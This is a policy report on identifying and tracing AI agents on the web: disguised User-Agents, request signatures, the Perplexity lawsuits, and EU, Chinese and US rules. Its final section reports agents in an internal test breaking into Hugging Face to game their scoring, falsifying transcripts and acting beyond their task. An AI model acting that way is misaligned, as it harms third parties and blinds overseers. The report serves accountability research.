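If one of those six visited the utility's portal, its visit would look in the log like someone at home using Chrome. Some developers advertise this. Browser Use, for example, markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

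These figures describe what developers document. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so a developer may disclose more than it writes down. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. Thirteen of the agents were business platforms, which generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI, so two companies could use the same platform and make opposite choices.

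The number of signers has risen since then. Fingerprint lists Manus, one of the thirty, among the companies that now sign, and Google has started its experiment. The group is still small, though. Others might hesitate to join because Manus was the only agent that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### What an unproven name costs

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* measured this drawback in October 2026 with a system called PARALLAX. The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular web domains. They removed those that didn't return a page to Chrome and merged duplicates, such as one search engine's 137 national domains, which left usable results for 4,705 sites.

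They visited each page repeatedly over a minute or two, changing only the name in the User-Agent string. Three visits used Chrome's name and fifteen used others, in random order. They counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits had succeeded, to avoid mistaking an offline site for one that refuses agents.

| Name given | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An invented research bot | 5.7% |
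| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |

ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites and an altered page on about 5%. When the researchers returned four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals aimed at AI names happened again.

The refusal rate depends on where the visitor connects from and on the kind of site. On a sample of home pages, sites refused ChatGPT-User 16% of the time from a home connection and 12% from a data centre in Australia. Travel sites refused the AI bots that fetch pages for users 37% of the time and online shops 29%, compared with 11.5% for software and documentation sites. Users are therefore most likely to have their agent refused when they want it to book or buy something.

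An operator can't avoid refusals by reading robots.txt. Of the refusals these fetchers received, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt files didn't exclude them, and 62% of the sites that did exclude a fetcher served it anyway.

The researchers then used Claude to request 180 pages through Anthropic's real fetcher. These pages had all refused the researchers' own program when it called itself Claude-User. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of them and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. The sites blocked only 2%. So most of these sites allowed Claude but blocked a program that couldn't prove it was Claude.

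That proof came from the real fetcher's network address, which was in a range that Anthropic publishes. The real fetcher also ran on different software, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers couldn't sign requests as Anthropic, so the experiment doesn't show how many sites would have accepted a signature. It also covered only one company's fetcher, so the 77% figure doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT-User's refusals.

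### Two opposite incentives

A company whose addresses websites recognise has good reason to declare its agents. An operator without such addresses has good reason to hide them.

Suppose 100 popular sites would all serve an ordinary browser. At the study's rates, about 82 of them would also serve a program that called itself Claude-User without proof. The real fetcher failed on 5% of the pages that had served the unproven copy, so it would reach about 78 of those 82 sites. It would also reach about 14 of the other 18, for a total of 92. This estimate is rough because it mixes rates for sites with rates for pages, but it suggests that proof restores more than half of the access an agent loses by identifying itself honestly.

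A perfectly disguised fetcher would still reach all 100. The real fetcher reached fewer partly because it skipped some pages to respect the sites' wishes. Disguises are rarely perfect, and about a tenth of the sites that served a full browser refused a simpler program that claimed to be Chrome. Even so, when such a program dropped its AI name and called itself Chrome, between 61% and 69% of its refusals disappeared.

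Access affects the quality of the agent's work. The researchers gave six language models either the normal page or the refusal notice and asked them to summarise it and answer a question about the site. The refusal notice led to a materially different answer 83 to 100 percentage points more often than an ordinary change in the page did. A user comparing two assistants would probably prefer the one that got the page, without knowing that it had used a false name.

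A site can also show different content to an agent that identifies itself. One major news publisher added a bank's sponsored text to its page for every visitor using an AI name, but not for browsers or a visitor calling itself Googlebot. The researchers found only four sites that added text for AI systems, so this is a much smaller deterrent to identifying an agent than the risk of being refused access.

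Signatures could change the incentive for small operators. The maintenance company rents its servers, so it has no address range of its own to publish, but it owns a domain and could publish a key there. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* recommends signatures for this reason. The benefit depends on websites accepting signatures from companies they have never heard of, and registration at Cloudflare makes that harder. Until websites accept them, the company would be paying to add signatures that might only make its agent easier to block.

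Operators also have a longer-term reason to identify their agents honestly. A site that catches an agent in disguise may block everything from its developer. Cloudflare warns in *Signed agents* that an organisation which repeatedly fails to identify its agents may lose verified status for all of its bots. This threat matters most to companies that already have verified bots, and an operator that has never registered anything can ignore it.

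### Perplexity and the undeclared browser

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has been at the centre of two disputes over whether an agent acting for a user must identify itself as an agent.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get round websites' instructions. Staufer and colleagues recount that Perplexity publishes the names of two bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but that Cloudflare documented other crawlers that used generic identities to evade blocks. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant", so rules written for crawlers shouldn't apply to it.

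The analogy is reasonable for a single page that someone has asked for. A person who sends an assistant to a library doesn't expect the librarian to demand to know who the assistant works for. The analogy is less convincing for a program that collects pages in bulk, and a website can't tell the two apart if neither gives a name. It is also a better argument for ignoring robots.txt than for using a false identity, because an agent could call itself Perplexity-User and still argue that robots.txt didn't bind it.

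The second dispute, between Amazon and Perplexity, went to court. It concerned Comet, a Perplexity browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

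Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to evade Amazon's barriers, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

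In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court relied on an earlier decision about Power Ventures, which kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the principle that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

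The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the steps:

1. The user's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
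3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The user's browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. They considered the assistant a tool, so in their view it was the user who accessed Amazon. They also worried that a broader reading could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

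Perplexity told the court that the assistant was like Safari, Apple's browser, filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the two analogies, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The underlying lawsuit went back to the district court. Amazon can still rely on its terms of service, which may be a serious threat to Perplexity. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that won an appeal over whether the hacking law allowed it to collect public LinkedIn pages. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a judgment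 that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

The appeals court therefore decided only that, with this design, Perplexity probably wasn't hacking Amazon by letting Comet pass as an ordinary browser. It didn't decide whether an agent should identify itself. As a side effect, the ruling gives developers that want to avoid lawsuits a reason to choose the design that is harder to trace. An agent in the user's own browser carries less legal risk under this ruling, but to a website its requests look like the user's. An agent that runs on its developer's servers contacts websites directly, which may carry more risk, though the developer can easily sign its requests.

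Amazon at least knows whose account Comet is using, so it could find the shopper if an order went wrong. But its records might not show whether the shopper or the assistant had chosen the item. That would be a minor problem if the item were a kettle, but a serious one at the water utility. There, the same design would show that an engineer's browser had changed the pressure, but might not show whether the engineer or the assistant had done it.

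Each side has a fair complaint. A site that can't recognise agents can't set different rules for them or warn a developer about a faulty one. But Amazon asked for a name so that it could refuse the agent, and it competes with the companies whose agents it would refuse. Online shops that want agents to identify themselves will probably have to offer some access in return.

### Whether a few companies become gatekeepers

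Signatures work best when a company checks them for many sites, which gives that company a lot of influence. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) accepted that signing each request was the right long-term approach but objected that Cloudflare's version let Cloudflare both judge agents and provide their access to sites. He thought this was good for Cloudflare's business but bad for an open web.

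*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* shows that decisions about refusing agents are already concentrated. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the sites in the study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. The two companies also behave differently from each other.

| Company in front of the site | Refused ChatGPT-User | Refused an unknown bot |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | 45% | 32% |
| Cloudflare | 27% | 0.9% |

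Akamai's pattern suggests general suspicion of bots, while Cloudflare's suggests rules that name particular AI companies, since unknown bots nearly always got in. The figures don't show whether site owners asked for those rules or never changed a default setting. Among less popular sites behind Cloudflare, 25% refused GPTBot and only 9% refused ChatGPT-User, which looks like the effect of a default setting that blocks training crawlers.

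Cloudflare has commercial interests in the outcome too. On the day it began accepting signatures, it opened a trial of a service that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. Rijo points out that a site has to identify a crawler before it can bill it. About 4% of the refusals in the study were requests for payment.

Supporters of the protocol answer that nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to use it. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, are developing it in public at the IETF. Any website can check a signature itself, and anyone can publish a registry of signers. Cloudflare hopes website owners will choose among many competing curators.

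This is a good answer to the fear that one company will control the technology. The water utility could check the maintenance company's signature without Cloudflare, and probably should, because it knows the company and has only a few contractors. The answer is weaker for an agent that visits thousands of sites, because the owners of those sites are unlikely to compare registries and most will keep whatever list their provider supplies. Many sites could therefore block an agent that Cloudflare leaves off its list, even if the agent can prove its identity.

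The current system is hardly more open, however, because address checks favour the few companies that own and publish address ranges. Signatures remove that advantage, since anyone who can buy a domain can publish a key, even if they leave large companies with another. A provider could reduce the remaining problem by publishing its reasons for refusing an agent and letting the operator appeal to someone else. Website owners could also ask for a setting that admits any signed agent at a low request rate until it misbehaves.

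Concentration can help investigators, because a company that handles traffic for thousands of sites can see that the agent guessing passwords at the utility is doing the same at forty others. But the company can also see a great deal of innocent activity, and a government that wanted to track someone's agent across the web would need to approach only a few companies.

### The comparison with HTTPS

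HTTPS shows that a voluntary security standard can spread across most of the web. Certificates once cost money and took some effort to install. Let's Encrypt made them free and automatic, and browsers gave site owners an obvious reason to adopt HTTPS when they began to mark pages without it as "not secure".

An operator with a domain can generate a key for Web Bot Auth at no cost and sign requests with free software. But agent operators have a much weaker reason to adopt it than websites had to install certificates. Signing can give a site grounds to turn an agent away, whereas installing a certificate didn't put visitors off. Online shops also wanted customers to know who ran them, while some agent operators would prefer that sites not know who is visiting.

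Websites also have no good equivalent of the browser warning for pages without HTTPS. Browsers could warn about every such page because every site was able to install a certificate. A website can't flag every unsigned request in the same way, because people's browsers send unsigned requests too.

HTTPS also has gatekeepers, because a handful of browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, and a site whose authority they reject becomes almost unusable. But Let's Encrypt gives a certificate to anyone who controls a domain, whatever the site is for. Cloudflare's programmes do consider an agent's purpose and conduct. This makes Cloudflare's list more useful to a website than a bare certificate, but it also gives the company more discretion than a certificate authority needs.

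Signing will probably spread first where a service can refuse unsigned agents without also blocking human users. Payment networks can do this because they register the agents they accept, and companies can do it on systems that only programs use.

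## Legal duties and official standards

Governments could require every agent to carry an identifier that traces back to its operator. As of December 2026, the EU AI Act doesn't require this, the US government relies on voluntary standards, and China has begun issuing identity codes that it plans to make compulsory. Narrower rules may exist in particular states or industries.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

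The AI Act covers logs in much more detail than identifiers. Its logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI components of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safe running of water supplies. The Act divides the logging duties between a system's "provider", which puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and its "deployer", which uses it professionally.

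1. Under Article 12, the provider must build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people notice risks and monitor how the system is working.
2. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
3. Under Article 26, the deployer must do the same with the logs it controls.
4. Under Article 21, a regulator with a good reason can ask the provider for its logs.

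The Act's preamble cites water-pressure monitoring systems as an example of safety components, so an agent that monitors the utility's pumps could well be high-risk, while one that only orders seals would not be. Six months of logs would also cover slow failures that a 30-day log would miss.

But Article 12 requires specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It doesn't require other systems' logs to name the instance, the user or the earlier action that led to the logged one. The maintenance company could therefore comply with a log that is hard to match with the utility's.

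Providers must also register most high-risk systems with listed purposes in an EU database, or in a national one if the system serves critical infrastructure. This is the closest thing in the Act to an agent registry. However, an entry describes a product, and nothing requires an agent to show that entry to the websites it visits.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent whose developer keeps giving it new tools might soon lose the exemption, but an old pump controller could remain exempt for years.

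### Disclosure and the agents left out

Article 50 covers many more agents and has applied since August 2026. Providers must design any AI system that deals directly with people to make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. In the scam-call scenario, the agent would have to tell the person who answered that it was an AI, but not who was running it. A scammer would presumably switch the announcement off.

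The duty is owed to people, so it doesn't help a website that receives an agent's requests. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks identifying text, images, audio and video as AI-generated, but these marks don't show who used the AI.

| Agent | Logging duty | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors water pressure for safety | Probably, from December 2027 | Only towards people it deals with directly |
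| Shops online for its user | None | Towards the user, unless it is obvious, but not towards the shop's website |
| Makes phone calls for a business | None, unless the purpose is high-risk | Towards whoever answers |
| Runs on a hobbyist's computer for personal use | None for the hobbyist | None for the hobbyist, though the software's provider may have to build one in |
| Works only for a country's armed forces | None | None |

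The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers. It also exempts much free and open-source AI, though Article 50 and the high-risk rules still apply. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the night-time attacker if the rival state's army had sent it.

### China's identity codes

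China already requires some identification of AI services. Otsuka and colleagues describe a filing system that gives the authorities a record of each registered public-facing service. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also had to carry hidden data identifying the system that produced it. Neither rule gives an agent an identifier to present when it contacts a website.

Three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued a policy document on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The document, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, proposes to "explore" registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, how it was deployed and its compliance certificates. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, testing and recalls. Oversight of office and entertainment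 agents would rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

The technical details followed in June, in a series of seven documents called GB/Z 185-2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), an agent gets an identity as follows:

1. A registration service checks the agent.
2. The service opens an account for the agent, assigns it a unique identity code and issues its credentials.
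3. Before two agents interact, each authenticates the other.
4. The service can later update, suspend, restore or revoke the agent's identity.

This is close to the registries that researchers have proposed, with a government-backed standard behind it. According to the public explanation, each code belongs to a single agent. That could mean a product or an instance, so it's unclear how the system treats thousands of short-lived copies of one agent.

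The documents are guidance, not law. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported in July that more than 2,000 agents in key industries had received codes in the first round. That is enough for a trial but must be a tiny share of the agents in use. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary pact whose first item is verification and trust systems for agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

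China's identity-code standards are voluntary, but the country's standards agency plans to make them mandatory once pilot users have tested them, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code, but gives no date for the change.

### NIST's voluntary standards

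Otsuka et al. found no US federal law on AI identity as of April 2026. The state laws they cite include California's SB 942, which requires machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content. Like the EU's marks, this disclosure is attached to the content an AI system produces, not to the requests an agent sends.

NIST does most of the federal work on this subject. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, removing obstacles to shared protocols, and funding research on security and identity. The first is meant to produce "voluntary guidelines", so companies wouldn't be legally required to follow them.

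NIST's cybersecurity centre had published its concept paper on agent identity twelve days earlier. The paper is mostly a list of open questions. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how to keep a tamper-proof log of an agent's actions and intentions, and how to link an action to a person's approval. They planned to build working examples from commercial products and publish a guide to them.

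More than 600 formal responses arrived, but the notice for a November talk by Galluzzo, one of the paper's co-authors, still described the project as "planned" (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August, argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post criticises common shortcuts, such as giving an agent a person's password or running it on someone's computer under that person's account. Running agents locally also makes it hard for an organisation to keep a central list of them.

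The post expresses more confidence about companies than about consumers. A company can give its own agents identities with existing tools such as SPIFFE and OAuth. A shop has little control over the agents its customers bring and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer. The post argues that the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords. That seems right, but NIST hasn't yet published the guidance that would make the secure method easy.

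### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government also relies on guidance. Its framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, treats identity as a way to establish who is accountable for each agent. Its cybersecurity agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and give them short-lived credentials, according to a summary by Otsuka and his co-authors.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of an international meeting in Singapore in May. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists "traceable identity" among ten principles. Under this principle, an agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify. It should also have credentials that expire, that cover only specified actions and that it can't pass on. The report divides the work among four parties.

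| Party | Duty | What it would mean for the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply verifiable facts about the model's origin and abilities, and announce material changes | The maintenance company learns that the model behind its agent has changed |
| Agent developer | Build the system that issues credentials, and let agents prove who authorised them and for what | The agent can show that Priya allowed it to read pressures |
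| Deployer | Set identity rules to suit the agent's work, and repeat the checks when the agent or its model changes | The company can't keep using old credentials after switching models |
| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to the environment in which the agent runs | A thief can't use the agent's credentials on another machine |

Organisations also need a rule for agents that keep running after the user's session ends. The agents' credentials could expire, pass to someone else or require fresh approval.

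These duties would close two of the gaps in a signed web request, which doesn't show whether the model has changed or the key has been stolen. But they apply only to the people who supply and run agents, not to the service that receives the requests. The maintenance company could fulfil every duty on the list and the utility could still let in an agent with no identifier. The Consensus is also, by its own description, "not a policy document", and none of these duties is binding.

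Governments seem to agree that agent identity matters, but they haven't agreed to require it. Bengio and his co-authors say that governance frameworks are converging on agent identity as a basic requirement, but the texts they cite only partly support this. Article 13 of the AI Act, one of their examples, is about giving deployers enough information to use a high-risk system properly, not about identifying an agent to strangers. They also say China's May document calls for a central registration platform, but the published translation only proposes exploring the idea.

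### Whether to make identifiers compulsory

The burden of identifying an agent falls on its operator, while much of the benefit goes to victims the operator may never meet. This is a good reason to doubt that voluntary schemes will be enough where one request can hurt many people. Two industry coalitions made a related point to NIST. According to Kotz's summary in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, organisations must be able to reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it, or trust will suffer, most of all in "high-value or high-impact use cases".

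A narrow mandate could apply to the service instead of the agent. For example, the law might require a water utility to refuse any automated request to its pump controls that lacks an identifier traceable to an approved contractor. The utility already knows its contractors, and a regulator can inspect the utility far more easily than it can find every agent.

This would also avoid a problem with rules based on an agent's purpose, such as the EU's. A general-purpose agent has no single purpose to regulate, since it might order a seal and later probe a router, but the pump controls are dangerous whatever the agent was built for.

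The mandate would make guessing passwords useless on those pages, because a correct password would no longer be enough to get in. It wouldn't reveal who sent the night-time attacker. A stolen key or a hijacked contractor's agent could still get through, so the utility would also need narrow permissions and good logs.

A mandate covering every agent would be much harder to justify. Someone who runs an agent at home would have to register it, protect its key and perhaps have it checked again after each change of model. Under the Singapore principle, this person would be both developer and deployer, without a company's staff to help. Many would stop running their own agents and rent one from a large provider, which would then see everything they did with it.

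Under a narrower mandate, this burden depends on which services are covered. A rule for a city's pump controls wouldn't affect hobbyists, who have no reason to access them. But banks, telephone companies and hospitals are high-stakes services too, and people have good reason to send their own agents there. For those services, a free and automatic way to get an identifier should probably be available before any rule requires one.

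State surveillance is the more serious objection. An agent may hold information about its user's illnesses, travel and friendships, and a compulsory registry would help a government connect the agent's activity to a name. The registry could also give the government a new way to punish people. Under China's documents, a registration service can suspend or revoke an agent's identity, and agents authenticate each other before they interact. If both practices became compulsory, officials with the power to order a revocation could use it to cut a critic's agent off from every other agent.

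One remedy is to require identifiers from companies' and governments' agents but not from personal ones, and to release a user's name only under a court order. Attackers could exploit the exemption by claiming that their agents are personal assistants. This would matter less if the most dangerous services refused all unidentified agents, including personal ones. The court-order requirement would protect users only in countries with independent courts.

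Legislating too early is also a risk, because no production-ready standard yet traces authority through a chain of agents, and a law could lock in a format that can't. China's plan to run pilots before making its codes mandatory is a sensible precaution. But if each country then requires its own code, an agent that works in both China and Europe could have two unrelated identities, and an investigator would need someone's private records to connect them.

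Compulsory logging raises fewer of these problems, because each company keeps its own records and no central registry is needed. For services such as water utilities, lawmakers could go further than the AI Act and require logs to include the identifier of every agent that changes a setting. The utility and its contractor could then match their records. The rule would not cover people's personal agents.

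## What tracing can establish after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. They used leaked credentials and software flaws, and worked partly through other companies' services. Hugging Face had no agent ID or signature to follow. The two companies still worked out whose agents they were, but not until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

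### How the two companies made the match

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines. The company uses language models to sort real threats from everyday noise in its security alerts, and it detected the intrusion from several alerts taken together. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. It also couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight one.

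Much of the evidence about the attack on Hugging Face came from a server that the agents had taken over, which a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the server while stopping the attack. It matched them with its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to its forensic timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). An investigator who had followed only the network address would have reached Modal's customer, who was also a victim.

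OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates on the other side.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems; staff trace it to the hacking test but see no link to Hugging Face |
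| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server's name alone would have been weak evidence, because an attacker could have planted it to mislead investigators. It was much stronger alongside two matching credentials and a shared account, and OpenAI could then check its own records.

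### Which records answered which question

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The researchers also had 1.2 million entries from an internal software store that the agents had turned into a message board.

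| Question | What Hugging Face knew on 16 July | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| Which instances acted? | A large swarm | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| Who deployed them? | Unknown | OpenAI |
| For which user? | Unknown | None, because this was an internal test |
| On which model? | Unknown | An unreleased research model for about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% |
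| Did a human direct the act? | Unknown | The agents' instructions set a different task, and many agents recognised that the attack was outside it |

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test answers, but METR concluded from their reasoning that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. METR's software classified this as the main motive of about 60 in a sample of 100 agents, though the researchers didn't have time to check those classifications carefully.

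METR also tested whether it had received enough transcripts by taking random messages from the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. The first 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so OpenAI supplied a much larger set. METR could then find the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages. Without the message board as a second source, the researchers might not have realised how much was missing from the first set.

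### What remained uncertain

The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR had to estimate it. About 7% of the transcripts were partly false, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The cases METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. A tamper-evident log would also have preserved the false entries.

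The message board may not have been intact, because agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thought the agents probably hadn't altered it much but couldn't be sure. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

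METR's remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also couldn't explain why many of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents left behind harmless test code that looked like real malware. Where Hugging Face staff couldn't tell the difference, they rebuilt the system.

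### Which proposals would have helped

Signed requests would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI didn't intend these agents to reach the open internet and so had no reason to give them a signing key. The requests that reached Hugging Face often came from someone else's machine anyway. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, one of them as a relay. An entry in an agent registry wouldn't have helped either, because the agents had no reason to present it.

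The stolen credentials would have led investigators to their innocent owners. Requiring a key held by the owner to use each credential might have stopped the agents from using them, but that would have prevented part of the attack, not helped trace it. Tests of writing style could have pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol for a few of the agents. The main model was unreleased, so outsiders had no samples of its writing for comparison.

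Sharing clues earlier would have been more useful. The companies were already in contact on 17 July. If Hugging Face had sent hashes of the stolen credentials and OpenAI had searched its records for them, they might have made the match three days sooner. Hugging Face could have sent the same hashes to every large AI company without revealing the credentials or accusing anyone. Those companies would have had to search for evidence against themselves, which they could agree to do routinely.

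Instance IDs would have helped with the reconstruction. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the software store. It removed the credential from new work in early July, but the agents found other ways to post. Most used names they had made up, often based on their tasks. If the store had stamped each message with an instance ID and an exact time, METR could have matched messages to transcripts far more easily. Outsiders would still have needed OpenAI to tell them what the IDs meant.

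OpenAI also had warnings it could have acted on. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the same kind of hacking test and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it fits the other evidence. OpenAI held the most important records throughout and didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

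### Three versions of the attack on the water utility

The utility's chances of tracing its night-time attacker depend on how the attacker runs the agent. The table compares three cases.

| Question | Signed agent, cooperative deployer | Unsigned agent, rented server | Open-weight model on the attacker's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which instance acted? | The deployer can say | The server's disk may show it | Only the computer itself can show it |
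| Who deployed it? | The signature leads to the deployer | The cloud company can name the account holder | The internet provider may be able to name a subscriber |
| For which user? | The deployer can identify the account | Often the account holder | Usually the computer's owner |
| On which model? | The deployer can say, and the model's host can confirm it | The model company can say, if the disk leads to it | Police can examine the model if they seize the computer |
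| Did a human direct the act? | The session log may show the instructions | Surviving logs may show them | Surviving logs may show them |

If the agent signed its requests, the utility looks up the signing domain and calls the deployer, which can stop the agent and save its logs that night without a court order. The deployer may also voluntarily tell the utility which instance and model were involved. Police would usually need a court order for the user's name and a warrant for the contents of the session, though the rules vary by country. If the deployer is abroad, the utility's government can ask the other country's authorities to obtain the records, a process called mutual legal assistance that can take months.

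When an unsigned agent runs on a rented server, the utility gives the cloud company the server's address and the exact times of the requests. The company can shut down the server for breaking its rules, but it should copy the disk first, because the disk may hold the only log. The police can ask the company to preserve its records while they seek an order for the customer's name, payments and logins, and a warrant for the disk.

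If the disk contains an API key for a commercial model, investigators can serve a second order on the model company. This could answer as many questions as in the first case, but it takes more requests, perhaps in more countries, and any of the companies involved may already have deleted its records. The customer may also have used a stolen card, or be a victim like Modal's customer.

When an attacker runs an open-weight model themselves, no deployer or model company holds a separate set of records. If the attacker connects from home, the police can get an order requiring the internet provider to name the subscriber, then a warrant to search the house. They can then examine the model and read any logs the attacker kept. If the attacker connects through someone else's machine, the police have to trace that machine first. If the computer is in the rival state, whose government refuses to help,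 the utility's government has no legal way to seize it. It may learn more from its intelligence agencies but may be unable to publish the evidence.

### How weak links multiply

Even when an agent carries an identifier, tracing an incident depends on several other conditions. Suppose investigators start with 1,000 incidents and want to find the deployer's record of each one.

| Step | Share that succeeds | Incidents left |
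|---|---|---|
| The agent presents a genuine identifier | 50% | 500 |
| The service keeps it | 80% | 400 |
| The deployer still has the log | 80% | 320 |
| The deployer cooperates | 70% | 224 |

Investigators can trace about 22% of the incidents, although every step works at least half the time. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. Giving every agent an identifier would help most, raising the total to 45%. If every deployer cooperated, it would rise to 32%.

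Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. But the steps may be correlated, since a careful deployer may be more likely to issue identifiers, keep logs and cooperate with the police. Suppose half the incidents involve careful deployers. Their agents all carry identifiers, and they keep logs 95% of the time and cooperate 95% of the time. The other deployers issue no identifiers, keep logs 65% of the time and cooperate 45% of the time. The averages are the same as in the table, but investigators could trace 36% of incidents.

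The extra successes all involve careful deployers, which deliberate attackers can avoid, so this result is less encouraging than it looks. If only 5% of attackers' agents carried a genuine identifier and the other figures in the table stayed the same, investigators could trace about 2% of attacks this way.

A second route can make up for some of these losses. If investigators could also trace 30% of incidents through cloud companies, independently of the first route, at least one route would work in about 46% of cases. Hugging Face and OpenAI succeeded through such a second route by matching stolen credentials instead of agent IDs.

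### From an agent to a state

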